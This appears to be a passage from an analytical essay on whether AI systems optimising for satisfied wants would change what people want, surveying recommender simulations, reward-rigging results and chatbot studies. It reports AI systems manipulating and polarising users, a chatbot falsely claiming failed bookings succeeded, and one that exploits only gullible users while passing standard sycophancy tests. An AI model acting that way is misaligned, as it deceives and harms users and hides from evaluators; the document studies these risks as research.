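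Because of the third effect, even the shortest horizon isn't safe. Myopic scoring sets H = 1 at every step, so the AI picks the action with the highest expected R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and ignores everything afterwards. Carroll and colleagues apply myopic scoring to a recommender that can show a user either ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later ones score worse.

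Suppose a trusting user gives 5 points for news and 8 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 1 for either, and clickbait turns a trusting user into a disillusioned one. A myopic recommender shows clickbait because 8 is more than 5. A recommender that plans over two steps earns 9 points by starting with clickbait and 13 by showing news first and clickbait second. It therefore saves clickbait for the last step, when losing the user's trust can no longer reduce its total. Carroll and colleagues find the same last-step clickbait in their version. They also find that it disappears if the system replans at every step and always looks at least two steps ahead, because then it never reaches a last step.

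Clickbait doesn't fit the argument from easily satisfied wants very well, though, because a disillusioned user is harder to please than a trusting one, and the recommender gains nothing from disillusioning her. The myopic objective creates an influence incentive only in the broad sense that includes side effects. Myopic scoring does remove the incentive that the argument describes, because a new want can't raise the score until a later step, which the system ignores. But this holds only if each step is scored by the old want. If Bob's first conspiracy theory were scored by his state of mind afterwards, the scoring rule would favour converting him even with a horizon of one step.

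Myopic scoring also doesn't undo a change that has already happened. An AI scored this way leaves the original Bob alone, since 10 is more than −100. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps showing him the material that keeps him one, since 100 is more than −100. Under the do-nothing baseline, he would have returned to his original state.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender as its engineers described it in 2016. It chose one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Such a system shows people videos, records how long their sessions last, and retrains its predictions on those records. Repeating this improves its choices, and if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy a system planning over the whole session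 would choose. Its effective horizon is then the length of the session, although it never plans beyond the next video.

Carroll and colleagues warn that real recommenders are more complicated than this. Accurate predictions are hard to get, users' circumstances change, and companies filter and reorder the results. Nobody had yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

Lengthening a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait could lead it to addict users instead. It can't get someone addicted in a single step, but it might over many, and addiction could bring high reward over the same long horizon that makes clickbait unrewarding. A designer may therefore have to choose which kind of influence to risk. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case and leave open whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

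### When the change does not pay

The break-even condition shows where premise 4 fails, most simply when a person is too hard to change. Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation suggests that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can influence them easily often will. In Alice's case, if persuasion took 30 evenings instead of three, the assistant would need a horizon of 41 evenings.

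Designers could impose that delay. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a cap on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in a single step, and a separate budget for the total shift over the horizon. A single-step cap makes k larger, which delays the change but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be shorter than the formula suggests, because Alice might start rating burgers higher when she is only halfway persuaded. The total budget is the stronger protection. If it is too small to cover the distance from Alice's present tastes to burgers, the assistant can't get her there however long the horizon, though it could still look for an easier want closer to the ones she has.

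Wants that revert are another obstacle. Suppose Alice's enthusiasm for burgers lasts only three evenings before her worries return. Persuading her uses 26 points and saves 24, so the assistant loses 2 points each time. If the enthusiasm lasted four evenings, the saving would be 32 and the change would be worthwhile. The assistant might also be able to maintain the new want, which would be worthwhile if it took less than 8 points an evening and the horizon were long enough to recover the original 26. Maintaining Bob's new want takes no extra points, because the conspiracy theories that keep him converted are also what he wants to see.

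A short horizon protects Alice only from changes that take longer than that horizon to become worthwhile. With a limit of six evenings, the assistant has no reason to spend three of them persuading her to want burgers. But if one soothing message were enough to change what she wants, with no other drawback, the break-even horizon would fall to 1.25 evenings and the six-evening limit would no longer protect her.

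Finally, the existing want may already be easy to satisfy. If the assistant learned to cook healthy dinners that Alice rated 9, a new want could add at most 1 point an evening, and the original three-evening campaign would take 51 evenings to become worthwhile. If she rated them 10, a new want could add nothing. Greater ability therefore doesn't always make premise 4 more likely to hold, because an assistant that is better at persuading Alice is also better at giving her what she already wants. Which improvement matters more depends partly on whether the scale has a maximum. Alice's ratings stop at 10, but the programmer in the iron-atoms story could always come to want something more strongly, so the score could still rise after a want was perfectly satisfied.

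## How the measure of satisfaction decides which want is easiest

Alice rates every dinner from 0 to 10, so her assistant can compare 2 points for a healthy dinner with 10 for a burger. Premise 3, that the AI could produce a want easier to satisfy than the one it replaces, depends on a similar comparison. But few wants share a scale. A man who wants to finish a novel in May and to have quiet evenings in June doesn't measure the two in the same units. The designer has to choose the units, and that choice can determine which want the AI produces.

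### One pair of wants on three scales

Suppose a person wants X, and the AI can achieve at most 20 out of a possible 100 points for him. The AI could, without any loss, make him want Y instead, and then achieve 5 out of a possible 5 points.

| How the objective scores wants | Keep X | Switch to Y | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points as they stand | 20 | 5 | Keep X |
| Fraction of the maximum | 0.2 | 1 | Switch to Y |
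| Points, with Y's multiplied by ten | 20 | 50 | Switch to Y |

Multiplying Y's points by ten is like giving a length in millimetres instead of centimetres. Any multiplier above 4 would change the choice to Y, and so would adding 16 points to Y's score.

Changes like these make no difference while the person's wants stay fixed. If he wants only X and the AI has plans worth 20, 12 and 5 points, multiplying by ten gives 200, 120 and 50, and the first plan is still the best. The same is true when outcomes are uncertain. If the function u describes someone's preferences, then au + b describes them equally well for any positive a and any b. But an AI that can choose the person's want compares

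a₁u₁ + b₁ (if he wants X) with a₂u₂ + b₂ (if he wants Y)

and his preferences don't determine the a's and b's.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, prove a general result about agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent she asks for advice. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", and she maximises whichever function she ends up with, she asks her mother. If the doctor function gave 11, she would ask her father, even though her parents' opinions had not changed.

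Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. One way their agents can steer their own learning is to manipulate the human who supplies the answers. The algebra is the same if the answer is a want that the agent has changed in that person.

Now suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off the score under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that scores 9 and asking the father scores 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker function alone, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor function alone. The child has chosen the action that is worse under both functions in order to be scored by the one that gives higher scores. The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy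 sacrifice reward in this way. The relabelling must preserve mixtures of reward functions, as changing one function's units does. A process can therefore behave sensibly on the designer's scale and badly on another that would have been just as reasonable.

The choice of units can also determine whether an agent asks at all. In one of the paper's simulations, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent can walk to some money, worth 10 under the banker function, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Until it asks a parent, it gives each function half weight. The trained agent takes the money without asking, which earns 4.9 under the equal weighting but −0.1 under the doctor function. If the money had been worth only 1, taking it without asking would have earned 0.4, less than the 0.7 from asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope.

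### Adding up several wants

People have many wants at once, so the designer also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose Alice has three equally strong wants, which the AI can fulfil to 90%, 50% and 10%. In the table, the unfulfilled part of each want counts as frustration.

| What the AI does | Total fulfilment | Average fulfilment | Total frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her wants alone | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
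| Adds a fourth want, completely fulfilled | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Removes the hardest want | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Removes all three | 0 | undefined | 0 |

An AI that maximises total fulfilment adds the fourth want, which might be a want for the kitchen light to be on when it already is. It then has the same reason to add a fifth. If the total also gives more weight to stronger wants, as the scores in the iron-atoms story did, the highest total comes from many intense wants that take almost nothing to satisfy.

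An AI that maximises average satisfaction could raise it by removing Alice's hardest want. Replacing all three of her wants with the want about the light would raise it further, to 1.

Scoring every want from 0 to 1 rewards certainty, which is also why Yudkowsky thought a ceiling on the score would fail. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides which colour an agent will play, and the agent earns 1 point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal, so that it earns the point if its side fails to win. Both goals are worth the same, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

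The frustration column corresponds to a position in ethics that Fehige (1998) calls antifrustrationism. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, he argues that a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, other things being equal. He writes, in a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences." An AI that followed this rule would gain nothing by giving Alice a want about the kitchen light. No number of satisfied new wants could make up for frustrating an old one, such as her second-order want to keep caring about her health.

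But the rule also gives the AI a reason to remove every want it can't completely fulfil, which is an extreme version of Epicurus's advice about Pythocles. The main objection to antifrustrationism, reported in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, is that it ranks an empty world above one where people have moderate pleasures and minor suffering. For Alice, it ranks wanting nothing above a life with a thousand fulfilled wants and one slight disappointment.

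Under premise 1, the rule doesn't count an erased want as a frustrated one, because once Alice's wants are erased, she has none left to frustrate. So the rule wouldn't protect her even if, as a defender could reply, she wants to go on having wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists eight critiques of antifrustrationism and invites someone to write a defence.

### Comparing a life before and after a change of taste

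Economists face a similar problem when a policy changes the tastes by which they would judge it. Their work on this dates back at least to Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). In *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) give the example of a planner who must choose whether to build a district for electric cars or for walking, cycling and public transport. They cite evidence that people who move from a city with good public transport to one that depends on cars tend to own fewer cars, apparently because they keep their old habits.

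The cost of a climate policy includes the value people place on what they give up. If a policy makes people care less about driving, its cost falls, even if the district and its buses stay the same. Mattauch and Hepburn conclude that when a policy changes people's preferences, those preferences are an unsound standard for judging it.

They consider several replacements. Meta-preferences might help with small changes, but nobody can ask future generations how they would like a city to shape their tastes. Deeper preferences, such as those for comfort and reliability, may be more stable, but they leave much of the design undecided and could themselves change over a century. Happiness could be measured the same way before and after the change, but an AI that used this measure would be maximising happiness rather than scoring outcomes by people's wants, so premise 1 would be false.

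In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve examines an attempt to build the scale from the person's own preferences. His example is Paul, a struggling artist. Paul ranks being a successful artist with an artist's tastes as best, which scores 1, and being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes as worst, which scores 0. Gambles between these two outcomes determine the other scores. If Paul is indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst, his present life scores 0.8.

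Paul's tastes then change, and he becomes a successful banker. He now thinks this is the best life he could have, so it scores 1. If each life is scored by the preferences Paul has while living it, the change raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. But Paul the artist would have given the banker's life 0.3. The change is still a gain on a scale that includes what Paul wants to want, because his second-order wants changed too.

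Voorhoeve thinks neither set of preferences is an adequate standard. The banker's preferences ignore the artist's interest in what he will come to value, while the artist's preferences judge the banker by values he no longer holds. The example assumes that nobody coerced Paul or damaged his ability to think, and Voorhoeve accepts that either might be a reason to discount his later opinion. If an AI converted Paul by wearing down his judgement, the figures would therefore be weaker evidence that it had improved his life.

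The scores also depend on which possibilities the scale includes. Suppose Paul remembers that he could be tortured, and torture becomes the new zero for both the artist and the banker. If the artist's old worst outcome now scores 0.9, his present life rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The banker's life still scores 1, so the gain from converting him shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. If the conversion itself reduced welfare by 0.05, the AI would now do better to leave him alone, although neither life has changed.

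Some changes of taste don't cause this difficulty. Voorhoeve imagines a woman who cares only about pleasure and is planning a birthday dinner. She likes fish now but will prefer steak by then. Before and after the change, she would rank every combination of meal and taste by the pleasure it gives, so she has a fixed standard for comparing them. We could compare Alice's burgers with her healthy dinners just as easily if she had only ever wanted enjoyment from food. But she asked the assistant to refuse her unhealthy food, which suggests she wanted something else as well.

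### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

A designer might hope to use scale dependence as a warning sign that an AI is changing what people want. If the AI is only finding out what people want, changing the units used to measure the satisfaction of different wants shouldn't affect which wants people end up with. The designer could therefore run the system again with new units and check whether people end up with different wants.

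The test would detect an AI that turns people into engineered fanatics, each devoted to a single goal. Such an AI chooses whichever goal scores best, and changing the units can change its choice. But the AI could also turn people into yes-men, who agree to whatever it does and want whatever it supplies.

Suppose that half the time the AI can supply only X, and half the time only Y. The average scores, using the figures from the first example, are:

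| Scale | Fanatic for X | Fanatic for Y | Yes-man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points as they stand | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Fraction of the maximum | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Points, with Y's multiplied by ten | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Changing the scale changes which fanatic scores higher, but the yes-man beats both fanatics on all three scales because he is satisfied with whichever good is available. Even if the AI could always supply both goods, he would score as high as the better-scoring fanatic. The designer could rerun the system with new units, find that people end up with the same disposition each time, and wrongly conclude that the AI wasn't influencing them. According to the theorem about riggable processes, some relabelling would reveal the problem, but the designer would have to find that relabelling.

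Turning someone into a yes-man isn't always the AI's best option. It may be harder to make someone agreeable about everything than to give them one new enthusiasm. And if the objective counts the strength of wants, a yes-man who wants everything half as strongly as a fanatic would average only 17.5 on the last scale, against 25 for the fanatic for Y. If the objective counted only frustration, a completely satisfied yes-man would score no higher than someone who wanted nothing.

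### Whether the argument needs a correct scale

Premise 3 depends only on the numbers in the AI's objective, even if the designer chose them carelessly. The AI could therefore favour Y over X even if there is no fact about which want is easier to satisfy.

The choice of scale can make premise 3 false, as it does when X scores 20 and Y scores 5. But a capable AI would have more than one alternative to X. If it could produce nine, and the choice of units didn't depend on which want the person started with, the original want would have only about a one in ten chance of scoring highest. Its chance of being kept would be better than that, because changing people to have a want that scored only slightly higher wouldn't be worth the effort.

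A designer could also choose units that protect existing wants, for example by counting any new want at a tenth of its value. But this is in effect a penalty for changing wants, so it makes premise 5 false instead. It also requires the AI to know which wants are new.

Scale dependence is a much bigger problem for predicting which want the AI would choose. A want can look extravagant and still take few resources per point of satisfaction. Suppose a palace takes 100 units of resources and scores 1,000 for someone who wants palaces, while a bowl of soup takes 1 unit and scores 1 for someone who wants soup. With 100 units, the AI can produce 1,000 points by satisfying the person who wants palaces, but only 100 by satisfying the person who wants soup. It would therefore make people want palaces, and anyone looking for signs that people had become content with less would see the opposite.

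## Do trained systems change what people want? The evidence

Bob is a fictional example, written so that he becomes a conspiracy theorist in a single step. Two of the argument's premises can be tested outside such examples. Premise 2 is that an AI can change people's wants, and premise 6 is that the system searches well enough to find that doing so helps it meet its objective.

Few experiments measure wants directly. Most record what people click, what they believe, or how far they agree with a statement, often within minutes of the influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that behaviour and preference shape each other, and that a new behaviour often comes first. A change in clicks may therefore be an early sign of a new want, or just a response to what was on the screen. *Constructive Alignment* separates preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals,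 sense of identity, and broad values. An experiment that makes someone want to watch football videos one afternoon is very weak evidence about changes in the other layers.

If a system changed what people want only as a side effect, the change is not evidence that the system had found the strategy the argument describes.

### Simulated users

A company might judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out that the recommender could improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they were easier to predict. They asked whether the training method, as well as the objective, affects which of these happens.

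Krueger and colleagues' simplest reinforcement-learning test has no users. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous choice. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Its training objective counts only the present step, so it ought to defect every time, and with a basic learning method it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. Copies that tended to cooperate also collected points from their earlier cooperation, so they survived.

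Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without a population of agents. In three of five runs, agents set to ignore future rewards still cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to receive the reward for earlier cooperation just as it cooperated again, and it credited the new action instead of the earlier one. A designer who sets a system to consider only immediate rewards may therefore still get one that acts to increase future rewards.

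Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Its simulated readers come in several types, each with its own interests and level of loyalty to the service. A small neural network chooses the article at the top of the page. The reader's interest in that topic then rises, and her loyalty rises or falls depending on how much the topic interested her. The researchers stress that these shifts happen "by construction". They tested whether population-based training would enlarge the shifts, and over 20 trials it did. With it, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further.

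The audience also typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. That raises accuracy without changing anyone's mind, because the readers who are hard to predict stop coming. An AI that maximised a population's average satisfaction could similarly raise that average by driving off people who are hard to please.

Only recommenders with accuracy above 60% showed the extra drift. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. This fits the expectation that premise 6 becomes more likely to hold as systems improve, though it is a single result from a very simple world.

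In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) gave their recommender an explicit incentive to plan ahead. It recommends 30 articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and is rewarded for clicks. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left", starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that showing a user articles from the opposing side raises his chance of clicking articles from his own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

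The trained recommender used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's political leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, until about halfway through the session. After that it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already liked. It followed the same pattern with politically lopsided users who had not appeared in training.

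The recommender would accept the lost clicks because it could still get more in total. Showing the strong-left user only left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to take him to the ceiling, those eight would earn an average of 0.8 clicks and the other 22 would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose that a recommender exploits its influence in this way if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This recommender meets this condition, because in such a world showing left-wing users a long run of right-wing articles would only have lost it clicks.

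Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for the first ten steps, then stuck to the one with the best click rate. It earned a similar total. They find this alarming, because training kept settling on the polarising strategy even though a gentler one did about as well. The result also suggests that the polarising strategy gained rather little. The comparison isn't clean, though, since ten random recommendations will include some that polarise the user.

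The study is weak evidence for premise 6. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to converge on the best policy, and they applied it to a tiny problem. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but only the chance of a click changes in the simulation.

### A simulation of cheaper wants

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) is the closest match to the argument. It studies the incentive to shift users' preferences "so they are easier to satisfy", and gives two reasons why one preference might produce more engagement than another. There may be more content for it, or people may hold it more strongly, which are the same two advantages iron atoms had over X.

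In their simulation, a user's taste is an angle, and he likes an item more the closer its angle is to his. Users start with tastes around 130°. People with tastes near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. At each step, a user moves towards a taste that he expects the recommendations to satisfy, balancing this against his present taste. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The simulation therefore assumes that users form adaptive preferences, and the recommender only has to steer them towards tastes that produce more engagement.

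The researchers compared a recommender that considered only immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They scored the items users chose by the tastes users had when they chose, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, which served as a rough do-nothing baseline.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
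|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% and made users' tastes converge. The items they ended up choosing had almost no value by their initial tastes. The recommender that did not plan ahead shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

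The last row shows the effect of a penalty for shifting tastes. Carroll and colleagues changed the objective to weight all three scores equally, so a recommender could no longer do well by giving users tastes that their earlier or less influenced selves would not have shared. The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30%. The paper calls this drop slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

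In practice, nobody can observe users' tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on the recorded choices of simulated users to infer their tastes and predict how a new recommender would change them. A recommender trained using this model scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, at 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly. The method depends on an assumption about how tastes produce choices, but it still performed fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

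All six premises hold in this simulation, but the researchers built in premises 2 and 3 by making some tastes more profitable and making users willing to adopt them. They also chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they warn that some real settings won't be like this. The experiment tested whether a standard training method would find the opportunity once it existed. It did, with only six possible mixes of content to choose from at each step.

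### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation rule partly on a field experiment reported in Bail, Argyle and colleagues' *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018). The experimenters paid American Twitter users to follow, for a month, an automated account that relayed messages from the other political side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change wasn't statistically significant. The simulation simplifies these results by polarising both sides alike.

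Two large experiments during the 2020 American election found no significant change in political attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the algorithmically ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures.

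These results count against the idea that a feed must keep shifting people's politics to hold their attention. Facebook's algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, and removing it did not change their attitudes. But the participants had already used the algorithm for years. If it had changed their attitudes early on, three months without it might not have reversed the change.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more engaged, and their views became more conservative on some questions, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. The algorithm had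 led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

This is the best evidence here that a deployed recommender can cause changes in attitude that last after people stop using it. It doesn't show that conservative opinions were easier to satisfy, or that the algorithm promoted them for that reason. It may have promoted posts that were already attracting attention, with the change in opinion as a side effect. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the algorithm's training rewards. Carroll and colleagues, in their paper on manipulation, note that platforms rarely give outsiders permission to study deployed systems, since the results might harm the platforms' reputation.

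### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot can argue with someone about what he wants, which a recommender can't do because it only chooses among existing items. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models, which also supplied the ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

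The chatbots learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, but much of it did not change what users wanted. In a therapy setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings when it supported them. In political conversations, it learned to agree with whatever the user already thought. In both cases, the chatbot gave users approval they already wanted.

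Other users were undecided about a choice, such as whether to try a cigarette for the first time. The researchers arranged for those who went ahead to have a good experience, which could raise the ratings they gave later. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Here training did reward the chatbot for changing users' decisions, because of how they felt afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

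The travel-booking conversations most closely match the argument. A user asks for a ticket, the booking tool returns an error, and the user tends to give a poor rating if the chatbot admits it. The chatbot often learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which deceives the user about whether a want has been met. But it also learned to question the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. After Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and relied more on steering users away from booking.

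The system couldn't supply the ticket, so it got better ratings by weakening the user's desire for it, much as Epicurus advised for Pythocles. The resemblance is limited because the "user" was a language model in a two-turn conversation, and dropping a request isn't the same as ceasing to want something. A real traveller might have closed the chat and booked elsewhere.

In most of these tests, every user was easy to exploit. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tried a version in which only 2% of users were, with backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. The pattern persisted when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility. Premise 2 therefore doesn't have to be true of most people for a system to exploit those it is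 true of. An average over all users could miss this effect, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The results are mixed for premise 6. The training method explored only through random variation among replies, yet it found these strategies in a model whose safety training discouraged them. Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. But when Williams and colleagues extended the planning horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour got no significantly worse than with one or two. The search was good at finding replies that brought immediate reward but not campaigns, which the argument mostly relies on. The researchers blame the training method and expect better ones to make such influence more effective.

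When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is poor evidence of either good or bad intentions.

### Chatbots and real people

Experiments with human participants don't rely on invented users, though most don't train the chatbot on the participants' reactions. Several recent ones concern sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter people and agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic chatbots, compared with non-sycophantic ones, raised people's ratings of how far they were in the right by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53. The first effect was stronger among people who already viewed AI favourably.

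The sycophantic replies changed a judgement and an intention, but possibly no lasting want. Someone can refuse to apologise to a friend and still want the friendship. But people also rated the sycophantic replies 0.38 points higher, and their stated likelihood of returning rose by 0.51. A company that trained its chatbot on ratings or repeat visits would therefore reward the version that changed people, even if the company didn't care how their quarrels turned out.

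*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. One study randomly assigned people to take advice over a period from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. The paper concludes that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time.

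If that is right, people can come to use a chatbot more without finding its company any more appealing. Alice might turn to her assistant more often because her friends had started to seem like hard work. Unlike the programmer in the iron-atoms story, she would keep her original want for company, but she would find human company less satisfying. In this experiment the change was a side effect, because the researchers assigned the chatbot's manner and did not train it to put people off their friends.

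*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use instead. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They used an automated system to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The value category covers people who hand moral questions to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether a partner is "toxic".

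Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Less severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, since a single transcript rarely shows what a person valued before or after the conversation. In a few conversations the harm was visible. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that their values hadn't changed but their actions no longer matched them. If the AI had succeeded in changing what they wanted, they would have been content with the messages.

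Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline. A preference model, the reward function in training from human feedback, sometimes favoured such replies, though its developers had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness. This is evidence that common training signals can reward this kind of influence, but it doesn't establish that the signals caused the influence. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

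The strongest evidence that AI can change people's attitudes comes from deliberate persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the attitude experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

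Much of the advantage came from how much information the AI could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Donating money is stronger evidence of a changed attitude than a rating is, but one donation doesn't show a lasting inclination to give. Participants rated their attitudes straight after the conversation, when any effect is likely to be strongest. The researchers also told the AI to persuade and chose what it should argue for. The results therefore show that it can push people in a chosen direction, which premise 2 requires, but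 not which direction it would choose for itself.

Some of this persuasion may be closer to what Russell calls updating a preference than to changing one. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people while 95.7% of its claims scored above the study's threshold for accuracy. Someone who changes her mind about a policy after learning true facts may still want the same outcome, such as shorter hospital queues. But the AI may have chosen those facts for their effect. People in the study were harder to persuade when the chatbot told them it was trying to persuade them.

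Tailoring messages to each person would presumably help a system move people towards wants that are easy to satisfy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that studies disagree about how much tailoring helps. One found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a larger set of experiments found only small effects.

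### Whether anyone has moved people to a cheaper want

The table sorts the main findings by what changed and by the reason for the change.

| Evidence | What changed | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues | Simulated readers' interests, and who the readers were | Selection for accuracy rewarded it |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Simulated chance of clicking | Clicks rewarded it |
| Carroll and colleagues (2022) | Simulated tastes | Engagement rewarded it |
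| Williams and colleagues, booking test | Simulated users' requests | Ratings rewarded it |
| Meta feed experiments | Time spent, but not attitudes | No attitude change to explain |
| X feed experiment | Stated attitudes and accounts followed | Unknown |
| Sycophancy experiments | Judgements, intentions and feelings about other people | Side effect, though ratings could reward it |
| Sharma and colleagues | Some beliefs and actions; mostly only the potential for change | Unknown, though users rated it highly |
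| Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated attitudes and donations | Researchers told the AI to persuade |

None of these studies shows a trained system moving real people towards a want because it was easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues' recommender did this to simulated people, and the booking chatbot did something similar. The studies of real people don't show whether training had rewarded the system for changing them, and none establishes a lasting change in what someone fundamentally wants.

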